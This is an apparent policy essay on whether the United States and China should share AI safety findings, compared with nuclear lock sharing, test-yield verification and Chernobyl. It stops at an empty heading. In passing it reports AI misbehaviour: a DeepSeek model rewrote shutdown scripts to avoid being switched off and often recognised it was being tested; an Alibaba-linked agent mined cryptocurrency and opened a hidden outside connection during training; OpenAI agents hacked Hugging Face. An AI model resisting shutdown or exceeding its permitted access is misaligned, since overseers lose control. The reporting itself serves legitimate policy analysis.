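A realist in Washington would expect the United States to give a joint agency more than it got back. American laboratories have stronger models and publish more about the dangers they find in them, so they would probably supply the most valuable files. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio reasoned similarly about chips in May 2026, saying it would be "dumb" to sell cutting-edge technology to "a country that could reverse engineer it and leapfrog it".

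People in China make the opposite complaint, that Chinese companies give away their models and explain how they trained them, while American companies sell access to theirs and choose the customers. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reported that President Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". Some Americans accept part of the complaint. After interviewing Brian Tse, who heads the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI, the podcast The Cognitive Revolution said in *Chinese AI* that Chinese companies are much more open than American ones in some important ways.

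Both complaints are partly right, because the two countries are open about different things.

| What they could share | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Mostly closed for the best models | Mostly open, sometimes weeks after launch |
| Technical reports | Little about training | Often detailed about training |
| Safety research | Large output, much of it from companies | Smaller but growing, mostly from universities |
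| Pre-release test results | Leading companies publish them, with gaps | Rare |
| Incident disclosure | Some public reports, and a duty in California to tell the state | Duties to tell the government, with little published |
| Government evaluations | Named results for Chinese models, few for American ones | Mostly anonymous results |

### Open models and closed ones

Chinese developers released the weights of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in 2026, and officials in Beijing evidently considered none of the releases an unacceptable risk, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*. These are strong models. GLM-5.2, from Zhipu (now Z.ai), could match Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on tasks that use software tools, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Within a day of its launch, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 took first place from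 Fable 5 on a widely watched coding leaderboard.

The contrast between closed American models and open Chinese ones has exceptions. OpenAI published two open-weight models in August 2025, and Alibaba kept its largest Qwen model of that year closed. Moonshot first offered Kimi K3.1 Pro only through its own service and promised to release the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026).

Chinese developers also tend to explain more than American ones about how they build models. DeepSeek's technical reports describe its designs and training methods in enough detail for other engineers to reuse them. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and methods, citing competition and safety, and the leading American companies have mostly done the same since.

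Americans already benefit from China's open AI models. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, the company's staff tried to defend it with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open Chinese model instead. Hugging Face's chief executive gave this account to the UN Security Council, according to Roytburg (2026) in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. His company's business depends on open models, so he had a reason to tell the story. Others in Washington see the same openness as a danger. *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable open models and calls Chinese systems a growing threat to national security.

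Open weights would also add little to what Americans gain from an agency, because they can download Kimi K3 with or without it. Chinese officials could reply that their companies might stop publishing weights. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* suggests that Beijing might allow the release of a Chinese model as capable as Mythos with little interference, limit it to ministries and trusted companies, or keep it secret. If Beijing restricted or hid such a model, American testers would lose much of what they now get for free, and Chinese test results would become far more valuable to them.

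### How much Chinese laboratories publish about safety

Chinese companies are much less open about what their models might do wrong. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It could match published safety results to only 31 of them (3.6%), and only nine had results available by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The 857 must include many small or old models that nobody would expect to be dangerous, and the companies may have run tests in private. Even so, most of the important releases had no published results at launch.

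The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, asks seven experts to grade companies on safety. The table gives some of the grades from its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence collected up to 3 June.

| Company | Country | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | B- | B+ |
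| OpenAI | US | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | US-owned | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | US | D+ | C- | D+ |
| xAI | US | D- | D | D |
| Z.ai | China | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | China | F | F | D- |

None of the three Chinese companies has published a safety framework, which is a plan for deciding when a model is too dangerous to train or release, although Z.ai promised to publish one in its Seoul commitments. The grades somewhat favour Western practices, since companies earn credit for adopting a European code of practice and for answering the institute's own survey. The divide also isn't purely national, because the American company xAI scores about as badly as Z.ai.

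Chinese safety practice is improving, though from a low base. Seventeen Chinese companies have made voluntary safety commitments through an industry alliance, according to China Daily. Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). But universities do most of that research. Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as regulatory compliance, and the regulators care mainly about information security and political content, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). Some of the people its delegation met blamed American chip controls for leaving laboratories with less computing power for tests. The controls may have had that effect, but laboratories need hardly any computing power to publish the results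 of tests they have already run.

The best counterexample is Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), a safety evaluation that DeepSeek paid for and Concordia AI published on 26 November. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation and loss of control. The testers found that the model could help people find and exploit software flaws but could not complete an attack on a live target by itself. It also rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off, in 40% of relevant cases without added safeguards and 12% with them. The 40% figure matters more for an open model, because its users can leave the safeguards out. Both figures are uncertain because the model often seemed to recognise that it was in a shutdown test.

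DeepSeek could not revise or veto Concordia AI's findings, which gave Concordia more freedom than METR has at Anthropic. But Concordia could only query the model, and saw none of the internal evidence that METR saw. An exchange between the two countries could reasonably start with reports like Concordia's, because they contain useful findings and DeepSeek has already agreed to publish one.

### Incidents and government tests

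American companies have disclosed more about their accidents than Chinese ones, and have come under political and legal pressure as a result. After OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress cited the disclosure when they introduced a bill to require shutdown controls, and 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records (Last Week in AI, 2026). California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state since January 2026. A proposed federal law, the Frontier Act, would require incident reports from every frontier developer (Hashim, *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*).

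A Chinese standards body issued guidelines in September 2025 for grading and responding to AI security incidents, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. Companies in China must also report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, sometimes within hours. Little of this information reaches the public. One exception is a technical report in which a research team linked to Alibaba wrote that an agent called ROME had used the team's chips to mine cryptocurrency during training and had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer. American researchers learned about this serious failure haphazardly, from a paper whose main purpose was to present a new model.

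Government testing is uneven too. The American testing body CAISI has published results on DeepSeek's models by name. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, reports most of its test results anonymously, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. In July 2025 CAICT graded 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, and put nine of them at medium risk. It also found that most coding models lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to AI Safety in China. An American bank could not tell from an anonymous result which models to worry about.

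According to AI Safety in China, CAICT added frontier risks to its tests in February 2026. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, July 2026) describes a separate state-led benchmark that addresses data leaks and invented facts. Washington would do well to request the names behind CAICT's results, since the testing is already done and the names would reveal almost nothing about how anyone built a model.

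### What American companies hold back, and the Mythos refusal

American companies have started to withhold some assistance as well as model weights. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 initially downgraded or rejected some requests about AI development. *Claude Fable 5 curbs* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had aimed these limits at Chinese laboratories, but that Western researchers complained most. The company told Fortune (2026) that it did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their own chips, for example. It changed the limits within days but still defended the national security reasons for them.

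Chinese critics were angrier about the refusal of access to Claude Mythos because the model was useful for defence. It had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser, and could write working attacks without human help, sometimes for under $50 a run, according to the Future of Life Institute. Project Glasswing's members could use Mythos to repair such flaws, but no member was Chinese.

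At a closed meeting in Singapore, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic staff for access to Mythos, and the company refused. The Carnegie Endowment had organised the meeting as an unofficial dialogue, which often prepares the way for government talks. The request alarmed White House security officials, and American officials believed that Beijing had almost certainly approved it, according to a New York Times report summarised in Telecom Live's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reports that by August China was still promoting open AI abroad while privately worrying about the one closed American model it could not get.

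Anthropic had good reason to refuse, since a model that finds software flaws for a bank can also find them for a spy. The exclusion harmed Chinese users less than it might seem to, because they receive the same updates as everyone else when a Glasswing member repairs widely used software. It left software made in China less protected, since no member had much reason to check it. Chinese companies still tried to build their own version. In June, Beijing's 360 Security launched a model that it presented as an alternative, according to *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on* (Constantin, 2026).

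MacCarthy and Schonander think access to American models should stay off the agenda of the safety talks, and they quote Paul Triolo calling it "politically radioactive". A joint agency could offer more limited help by having an American laboratory run Mythos on Chinese banking software and report any flaws to the software's maker. China would get some of the defensive benefit without getting the model, but the maker would then have to tell its own government about the flaws.

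### Where reports of software flaws go

Under the 2021 Chinese rule on software flaws, companies that supply software or network equipment in China must report a flaw in their products to the industry ministry within two days. The rule encourages, but does not require, outside researchers to report flaws too. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program used in millions of systems, and told the American foundation that maintains it. The ministry suspended a security partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had been slow to tell the government.

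In a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that the ministry shared the reports with China's national emergency-response centre for computer networks. The centre's partners include a branch of the Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service. Microsoft had written in 2022 that Chinese state hackers were using a growing number of previously unknown flaws, and that the new rule was a likely reason. This evidence shows fairly clearly that Chinese intelligence can get the reports, but it is weaker on how often hackers use them, because neither Microsoft nor Cary and Del Rosso traced a particular report from a company to an attack.

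The US government also keeps some software flaws secret for use in spying. Under its Vulnerabilities Equities Process, officials from about ten departments and agencies, including the NSA and the Commerce Department, decide whether to tell a software maker about a flaw. They weigh the flaw's value for intelligence against the danger to people who use the software, and each year they review the flaws they have kept secret. In fiscal year 2023 the government disclosed 39 flaws, but it did not reveal how many it kept. Keeping flaws secret is risky. The NSA used one Windows flaw for years before someone stole and leaked the attack code, and in 2017 the WannaCry worm used that code to spread to computers in China and many other countries.

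The main difference is that American software makers have no general duty to tell Washington about a flaw before they repair it, so Beijing, under its reporting rule, learns about unrepaired flaws more reliably. The United States should therefore assume that Chinese intelligence will know about any flaw within two days of an American laboratory reporting it to a Chinese software maker. That is acceptable if the flaw is only in Chinese software, because China would mostly be learning about its own weaknesses. If American hospitals run the same software, the laboratory should prepare a repair before sending the details.

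Chinese engineers have the opposite worry, that American officials would keep secret a flaw the engineers had reported. The joint agency could avoid this by having whoever finds a flaw report it directly to the software's maker, as the Chinese rule allows, and to the agency only after a repair is out. The US government could also promise to send the maker any flaw it received through the agency, without first considering whether to keep it secret.

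### Knowledge of China, and rules China helps to write

Some former American officials think the United States would gain from talks even if China disclosed less. Jeannette Chu, who oversaw export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, calls dialogue a form of "self-preservation". She told an Asia Society event in July that Americans can learn from it where Chinese AI is going and what has succeeded or failed (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Americans can study an open model to see what Chinese engineers built, but only the engineers can explain which safety methods they tried and abandoned.

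Chu also said that Americans who cut themselves off could not understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Pursuing this second aim would make her first harder to achieve, because if Chinese officials believed that Americans came to safety meetings to find weaknesses, they would send diplomats instead of engineers and approve every sentence in advance.

Chinese scholars mostly favour an exchange, but not on terms that Washington sets alone. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants the two countries to exchange incident reports, evaluation methods and ways to red-team models and detect deepfakes. She insists on reciprocity and writes that China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US", according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026). She also warns against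 using AI security to justify restrictions on open models, scientific exchange and the movement of researchers.

Bessent said in May that the United States would put American best practices and "U.S. values" into AI models and "roll those out to the world". In an analysis, Fudan University interprets this as an attempt to write the world's rules. It also describes Chinese fears that someone might tamper with Nvidia chips when they passed through the United States for required testing before delivery. Chinese engineers could distrust an American safety test for the same reason.

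Beijing also has an alternative to a joint agency, which weakens any American threat to walk away from one. Roytburg reported that in July China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. However, the new organisation cannot give Beijing early knowledge of what unreleased American models can do, which is what it most lacks.

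Drafting the tests jointly would meet much of Cai's demand. If Chinese experts helped choose which dangerous abilities to test for and the thresholds for concern, Chinese companies would find it harder to dismiss a bad result as American politics. The United States would give up little, though it would have to accept some tests it considered less important.

### Which imbalances matter for safety

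The most serious imbalance for safety is that too few Chinese test results are available before release. A company can repair or withdraw a closed model but cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so a warning three months after launch is often too late. Unreported accidents at Chinese laboratories also matter because American laboratories might be about to make the same mistake. On the American side, the worst gap is in evidence about unreleased models that companies already use internally.

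Other imbalances matter much less. American companies do not make anyone less safe by hiding a model's size or training methods, though the secrecy annoys Chinese engineers who publish theirs. The number of safety papers each country produces is also a poor measure of one-sidedness, since anyone can read the papers.

Strict item-for-item reciprocity would solve few of these problems. The agency could demand one Chinese test report for each American one, but the two would rarely be worth the same. Suppose the American report is worth 5 to China and the Chinese report is worth 2 to the United States. At k = 2, Grieco's formula gives the exchange a value of −4 for the United States, so the United States refuses it even though it is one-for-one. Now suppose the American report also leads a Chinese developer to fix an open model before criminals use it against American hospitals, and that this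 is worth 3 to the United States. Both countries then gain 5 and the United States accepts, although the reports are still unequal.

Item-for-item exchange would also give laboratories a reason to save up findings to trade, and a laboratory with nothing to trade might send something trivial. Such an exchange would work worst for urgent warnings, since an American official who waited for China to send a warning of equal value might leave a bank exposed for weeks.

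A better rule would give both sides the same duties. Every developer of a frontier model, open or closed, would run the agreed tests before release and report whether the model had crossed a threshold. Each government would report the same kinds of incident. China would have to change more, because its companies now publish less about safety. American companies would have to report on models they use only internally. If Chinese companies failed to report, the United States could withhold unpublished research until they did. It should still send warnings about dangerous flaws in Chinese open models, because Americans use those models too.

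## Sharing nuclear weapon safety devices with Moscow and Beijing

The United States has had to choose before between making a rival's nuclear weapons safer and keeping a larger lead. In the early 1960s, it let the Soviet Union know how a coded lock could stop anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without orders. About twenty years later, China asked for help with the same kind of lock, and the United States refused.

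### How the lock works

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters a code. Harold Agnew, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, described a prototype in a January 1961 memo. A small decoder sits deep inside the weapon, and a cable connects it to a socket the crew can reach. Until the decoder receives the right code, it interrupts the arming circuits so that the detonators cannot fire.

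Early electronic versions of the lock took a four-digit code. Later ones took six or twelve digits and disabled the weapon after too many wrong attempts. A thief could still try to wire around the lock, so by 1964 scientists at the Livermore laboratory in California had found a way to make tampering ruin the weapon.

The basic idea of the lock is easy to explain without revealing the design of the bomb. A weapon's power depends mainly on the shape and materials of its nuclear core and the explosives around it, while the lock only controls an electrical circuit. A Soviet engineer who learned that Americans put a coded switch in that circuit, buried where it was hard to reach, would learn nothing about building a bigger or lighter bomb. Later locks are harder to separate from the bomb's design because their tamper protection is built into the weapon, so detailed drawings of that protection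 might reveal parts of the weapon itself.

### Locks meant for allies

According to the National Security Archive, American officials first wanted the locks to prevent an ally from seizing a weapon or a mentally ill person from firing one. In late 1960, members of Congress toured NATO bases with Agnew and saw allied aircraft loaded with American nuclear bombs and ready to take off. At one base, the only sign of American control was a young sentry with a carbine.

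Chet Holifield, who led the tour, told a closed hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962) that the United States had only token custody of these weapons, and that he worried about something like a "Colonel's Revolt". By then, President John F. Kennedy's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (White House, 1962), dated 6 June, had ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those held by American forces.

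The American military was wary. General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the same hearing that a hurried device could in effect disarm American forces. If a nuclear strike destroyed the headquarters that held the codes, the troops could not use their weapons. Even Holifield thought Kennedy had gone too far by including weapons that only Americans handled.

### Telling Moscow

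In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the locks in a speech at an arms control conference in Michigan. He explained their purpose and the principle behind them, but did not reveal circuit diagrams, codes or the lock's position inside a weapon. McNaughton was a senior official, so Moscow could treat the speech as government policy. Less is known about who else approved the disclosure than about who ordered the locks.

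Accounts differ on whether and when the United States shared PAL designs with the Soviet Union. Bucknall and colleagues write that it shared basic designs in the early 1960s, and that this was possible because the early locks were simple. According to another account, the United States first approached Moscow directly in 1971, and the Soviets were not interested. Both could be right if Moscow learned the idea from public statements and Washington offered more help later. In that case, this famous example of rivals sharing a safety device was closer to publishing information than to transferring it privately.

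The evidence on Soviet use is also thin. Thomas Reed, a former secretary of the US Air Force, wrote in his memoir that the Soviets never had PALs and relied on people watching other people. Anatoli Gribkov, a former Soviet general, implied that they did have technical controls at some point. Neither account shows that a Soviet lock came from the American idea. The case is therefore good evidence that Washington was willing to tell a rival about a safety device, but much weaker evidence that doing so made anyone safer.

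### Whether a safer arsenal is easier to use

The strongest argument against sharing the locks was that a government which trusts its control over its weapons can spread them among more bases, keep more of them ready to fire and move them toward the front in a crisis. American commanders dropped much of their opposition to PALs because the locks let them disperse weapons in a crisis without losing control of them. Soviet commanders could have used locks in the same way, which would have made their arsenal harder to destroy and perhaps more threatening.

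The argument for sharing missile locks with Moscow was that Americans would be among the victims if a Soviet officer fired without orders. A lock does not increase a missile's range, accuracy or explosive power, and a Soviet government that wanted to start a war could do so without one. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) describes the principle as keeping competitors safer to assure one's own safety.

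That answer is convincing for a country that already has missiles ready to launch, as the Soviet Union did. It is weaker for a country that keeps its warheads apart from its missiles, as China did for decades, because better locks might encourage it to put the two together. This is the same risk compensation that Stafford and colleagues found in their model of AI races. Nobody can measure it in the Soviet case without knowing whether Moscow used the locks.

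### The 1971 agreement and the 1988 experiment

The two countries' next step, an agreement signed on 30 September 1971 to reduce the risk of accidental nuclear war, required even less disclosure. Each promised to keep improving its own safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use, "as it deems necessary", so neither had to show the other what those safeguards were. They also agreed to notify each other immediately if an unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation, or unidentified objects on their missile warning systems, could lead to war. Each would give advance notice of any planned missile launch beyond its own territory in the other's direction.

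These notices could be revealing, since a government that reported a strange radar signal was admitting that its warning system had trouble interpreting it. But the agreement required no other disclosure, such as inspections or technical files, so it closely resembles the AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in 2026. It was more specific than the channel's published texts because it listed the events each side had to report.

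The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 went much further. A 1974 treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it, and the two sides disagreed about how to measure the size of a test. So each side invited the other's scientists to measure one of its explosions. Soviet scientists measured a test in Nevada on 17 August, and American scientists measured one at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, on 14 September.

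The American method used a cable in a hole drilled close to the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread through the rock, and scientists calculated the size of the explosion from how fast the cable shortened. They also measured the test from far away with seismometers, the method Moscow preferred. To help check the seismic method, each side gave the other data on five earlier tests.

Visitors therefore learned about the test site, the rock and the yield, but not the inside of the bomb. A cable so close to an explosion can also pick up electrical signals that reveal something about how the bomb works. Under the verification rules the two countries signed in 1990, the host could block those early signals. The visitors also had to bring two identical sets of equipment, so the host could examine one for hidden sensors while the visitors used the other. The treaty took effect that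 December.

For testing AI models, the yield measurements are a better precedent than the locks, because both sides got a figure they could trust while the host kept its design secret. Measuring yield was also easier than testing a model would be, because an explosion has one yield, which the host cannot change afterwards, while a model's score depends on how hard the testers try.

### China's request

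China made its request through Agnew, who had left Los Alamos in 1979 and in 1982 became the first Westerner to visit Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) recounts the visit from Agnew's recollections. Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and took part in many of the later exchanges, so his account is unusually detailed, but he is also defending work he helped to create.

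Agnew walked through the test tunnels and took rock samples home for American scientists, who wanted to know how the ground carried seismic waves. His hosts asked many questions about American weapons, and he said he told them very little. They also asked for help with PALs. Agnew passed the request to Washington, where Energy Department officials refused it, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow such help. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

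The legal reason looks weak. The treaty forbids nuclear powers to hand over weapons or control of them, or to help countries without nuclear weapons to make them. A lock is not a weapon, and China counted as a nuclear power under the treaty's definition because it had tested its first bomb in 1964, although it did not join until 1992. If Washington did approach Moscow about PALs in 1971, the treaty was already in force and did not prevent it.

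American scientists had reason to think that Chinese weapons needed better protection. In a 1994 paper for the Energy Department, Hecker and his colleagues concluded that China relied more on careful handling than on safe design. Its weapons apparently lacked both explosives that resist fire and impact and one-point safety, which keeps an accidental explosion at a single point in the surrounding explosives from setting off a significant nuclear blast. The group also suggested that Russia might already have helped China with PALs.

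### Exchanges between the weapons laboratories

American and Chinese weapons scientists had meanwhile come to know each other. A Chinese group that visited Los Alamos in 1988 included Yu Min, often called the father of China's hydrogen bomb. In 1990 five Americans toured Lop Nur and other weapons sites. Hecker writes that three of them were associated with intelligence analysis, and that the Chinese knew that only the other two were full weapons scientists at Los Alamos. In 1994 Chinese weapons officials asked to see the Nevada test site in return, and the Energy Department refused.

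After a visit to China's main weapons laboratory in Mianyang that October, Hecker recommended starting with basic research, the protection of nuclear materials, the conversion of military work to civilian use, and weapon safety. The State Department allowed work only on nonproliferation and safeguarding nuclear materials. Officials from six agencies supervised it. According to Hecker, most of Washington worried about espionage and about Chinese links to the weapons programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. Washington therefore refused to cooperate on weapon safety in the 1990s, well before anyone publicly accused China of stealing warhead designs.

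The remaining cooperation was useful but modest. Workshops began in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. In June 1998, at a civilian institute in Beijing, the two sides showed Chinese officials how locks, sensors and accounting systems could together protect nuclear material from theft. This helped the United States, which did not want terrorists to obtain Chinese plutonium, and revealed nothing about warheads.

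A realist could still defend the decision to leave out weapon safety. China tested a bomb the week Hecker was in Mianyang, without telling him. Chinese scientists had said they needed a few more tests for safety improvements. But Hui Zhang, a Harvard researcher whose history of the tests Hecker cites, found that this test demonstrated principles for more advanced warheads, which later helped China put several warheads on one missile. The same series of tests also produced safer explosives, so American advice on making warheads safer might well have helped China make them smaller too.

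### The Cox Report

The exchanges ended because of allegations of Chinese espionage that had little to do with them. In 1995 a Chinese informant gave the CIA documents with details of the W-88, an advanced American submarine warhead, and information on six other warheads. A House committee under Christopher Cox, which had been investigating satellite launches and rockets, took up the matter in late 1998. Its report, finished in January 1999, concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American thermonuclear weapons and could use some of it in its next missiles.

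A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the damage for the director of central intelligence that spring. It agreed that China had obtained classified design information by spying, and thought this had probably sped up Chinese work by showing which paths to pursue. But it thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones, and it found no resulting change yet in the missiles China had deployed. Scholars at Stanford University wrote that the Cox Report got some important facts wrong and drew unwarranted conclusions.

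Press accounts made the accusation against Los Alamos famous. On 6 March 1999 the New York Times, citing American officials, reported that China had stolen secrets there and that the FBI suspected a Chinese American scientist. The government fired the scientist, Wen Ho Lee, two days later. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, and he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information. The newspaper admitted in 2000 that its coverage had fallen short of its standards. Hecker writes that nobody has proved the claims of Chinese spying at Los Alamos, though he calls Lee's security violations egregious.

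None of these findings traced a stolen design to the laboratory exchanges, and the Jeremiah panel advised Washington not to abandon scientific contacts. Washington abandoned them anyway, with American agencies and Congress strongly discouraging contact, and the Chinese government cut off the Energy Department's laboratories for several years.

When both sides considered resuming cooperation in 2004, a Chinese general, Qian Shaojun, demanded a letter stating that their earlier work together had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who ran the American weapons complex, could get other officials to accept "legal" but not "beneficial", because the Cox Report had persuaded them that the United States could not have gained. The Cox Report had also humiliated the Chinese scientists, whose relatives wondered whether the scientists had stolen their achievements.

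Yet the Americans lost the rare view they had gained of China's secretive weapons programme. China continued to work with Russia's weapons laboratories, apparently on science more relevant to warheads than anything Washington had approved. Civilian cooperation recovered and led to a nuclear security training centre near Beijing, which opened in 2016. The American nonprofit NTI (2026), which held unofficial talks at the centre in July, says rivalry has since derailed official work on nuclear security too.

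### Why Moscow got the idea and Beijing did not

| | Soviet Union, 1962 | China, 1982 | China, 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Washington could share | The idea behind an early lock | Help with locks | Visits and joint research |
| Relations | Hostile, just after the Cuban crisis | Fairly friendly, with Moscow as a common rival | Mixed |
| Simplicity | An official could explain it in a speech | Basic idea still simple, newest locks complex | Scientists had to meet repeatedly |
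| Espionage fears | High, since Soviet spies had stolen bomb secrets in the 1940s | Not the reason officials gave | A reason for limits from the start, and decisive by 1999 |
| Domestic politics | Congress had pushed for locks on weapons in Europe | Officials refused privately | Republicans blamed President Clinton's engagement with China |

Friendlier relations do not explain why Washington treated Moscow and Beijing differently. It disclosed the idea to Moscow at one of the worst moments of the Cold War and refused Beijing when the United States and China were cooperating against the Soviet Union.

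Timing mattered in a narrower way, because in 1962 officials had no Non-Proliferation Treaty to cite and fear of accidental war was fresh. The treaty is the only documented reason for the 1982 refusal, but it did not clearly forbid the help, so officials may have had other reasons that they did not give Agnew.

There is good evidence that the lock's simplicity helps explain why American officials shared it with the Soviet Union. McNaughton could describe it without revealing anything about a warhead or hosting a Soviet visitor. But simplicity probably made sharing possible without guaranteeing it, so it explains less about China. American officials could have given Beijing the same basic description in 1982 and kept the newer designs secret.

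Espionage fears and domestic politics best explain what happened in the 1990s. Fear of spying narrowed the programme from the start, when few people outside the government knew about it. The exchanges continued for years after officials learned of the informant's documents, and stopped only after the accusations became public and turned into a partisan dispute. A joint AI agency could be just as vulnerable to a theft that had nothing to do with it.

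RAND draws a cautious lesson for AI from the PAL case. It recommends talking to China about risk management procedures and incident reporting, which are less likely than technical work to improve Chinese models. Limiting talks to procedures would have been sensible for warhead design in 1994, but it would also have ruled out a disclosure about PALs that did the United States almost no harm.

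## Soviet nuclear safety exchange after Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, a reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test and spread radioactive material across Europe. Another reactor of the same type had had a similar accident near Leningrad in 1975. Chernobyl's director, Viktor Bryukhanov, told Soviet leaders in July 1986 that nobody had informed his staff about it, according to the National Security Archive's *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU* (1986), a translation of the meeting's working notes. Over the next few years, the Soviet Union told the West far more about its reactors than either side had told the other about locks for nuclear weapons, but at first it withheld one of the most important facts.

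### Accidents that Moscow had kept quiet

Both reactors were RBMKs, a Soviet design derived from reactors that made weapons plutonium. The ministry behind the design also ran the Soviet nuclear weapons programme. Mikhail Gorbachev's aide Anatoly Chernyaev wrote in *Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session About Chernobyl* (1986) that Vladimir Dolgikh, the Communist Party secretary for heavy industry, complained at the July meeting about the ministry's "super-secretiveness".

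After the Leningrad accident, the authorities set a minimum number of control rods that had to stay in the reactor. These rods absorb neutrons and slow the nuclear reaction. Anatoly Dyatlov, the engineer in charge of the fatal test at Chernobyl, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that the staff thought the limit was only meant to help them keep power even across the reactor. But the reactor also became much less stable with fewer rods in it. Dyatlov went to prison over the accident and had a strong motive to blame others, but the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) also concluded that the operators had not understood the danger.

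Secrecy is a weaker explanation for the failure to fix a flaw in the control rods, because some of the necessary information had reached people who could have used it. In 1983, physicists starting up a new RBMK at Ignalina, in Lithuania, found that lowering the rods from their highest position briefly sped up the reaction. A letter published by Forgotten Chernobyl reported that a slightly weaker version of the effect had already appeared at Chernobyl's reactor 3 and at reactor 4, which later exploded. The chief designer warned the other RBMK stations and promised to change the design, but did not do so. The Soviet Union had also failed to act on the publicly known lessons of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

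Moscow's silence after the explosion delayed its neighbours' response. According to *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020), Swedish scientists detected the fallout and worked out what had happened, and the CIA first heard of the accident from Sweden on 28 April. Iodine tablets protect the thyroid best if taken before exposure or within a few hours of it, but Polish officials, who had to judge the danger from their own measurements, did not begin giving out iodine until 29 April, three days after the explosion. The party leader of Soviet Belarus, just north of Chernobyl, told the July meeting that even his republic had not received the early reports sent to Ukraine.

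### Two flaws in the reactor

A reactor produces heat when neutrons split uranium atoms, and each split releases more neutrons. In an RBMK, graphite slows the neutrons, which makes them more likely to split atoms. Water carries away the heat and absorbs some neutrons. When the water boils, the steam absorbs fewer neutrons than the water did, while the graphite keeps slowing the rest, so the reaction can speed up and produce more heat and steam.

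Engineers call a steam bubble a void, and the void coefficient measures how much the reaction changes as steam increases. The coefficient was strongly positive in the conditions at Chernobyl that night, so more steam sped up the reaction. In most Western power reactors, the water itself slows the neutrons, so losing it weakens the reaction.

The second flaw was in the rods that were supposed to stop the reaction. Most rods had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part. The graphite kept water out of the space the absorber had left, which made the rod more effective when it came back down. When the rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the reactor with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod began its 18-second drop, the graphite pushed this water out, and the reaction sped up in the lower part of the reactor before the absorber arrived.

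Nearly all the control rods were at or near the top of the reactor when the staff pressed the emergency shutdown button at 1:23:40 a.m. Power had been about 200 megawatts shortly before, and it passed 530 within three seconds of the button being pressed. Nobody knows for certain what started the surge, but the IAEA's advisers later thought that lowering the rods had probably played a decisive part.

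### What the Soviet delegation told Vienna

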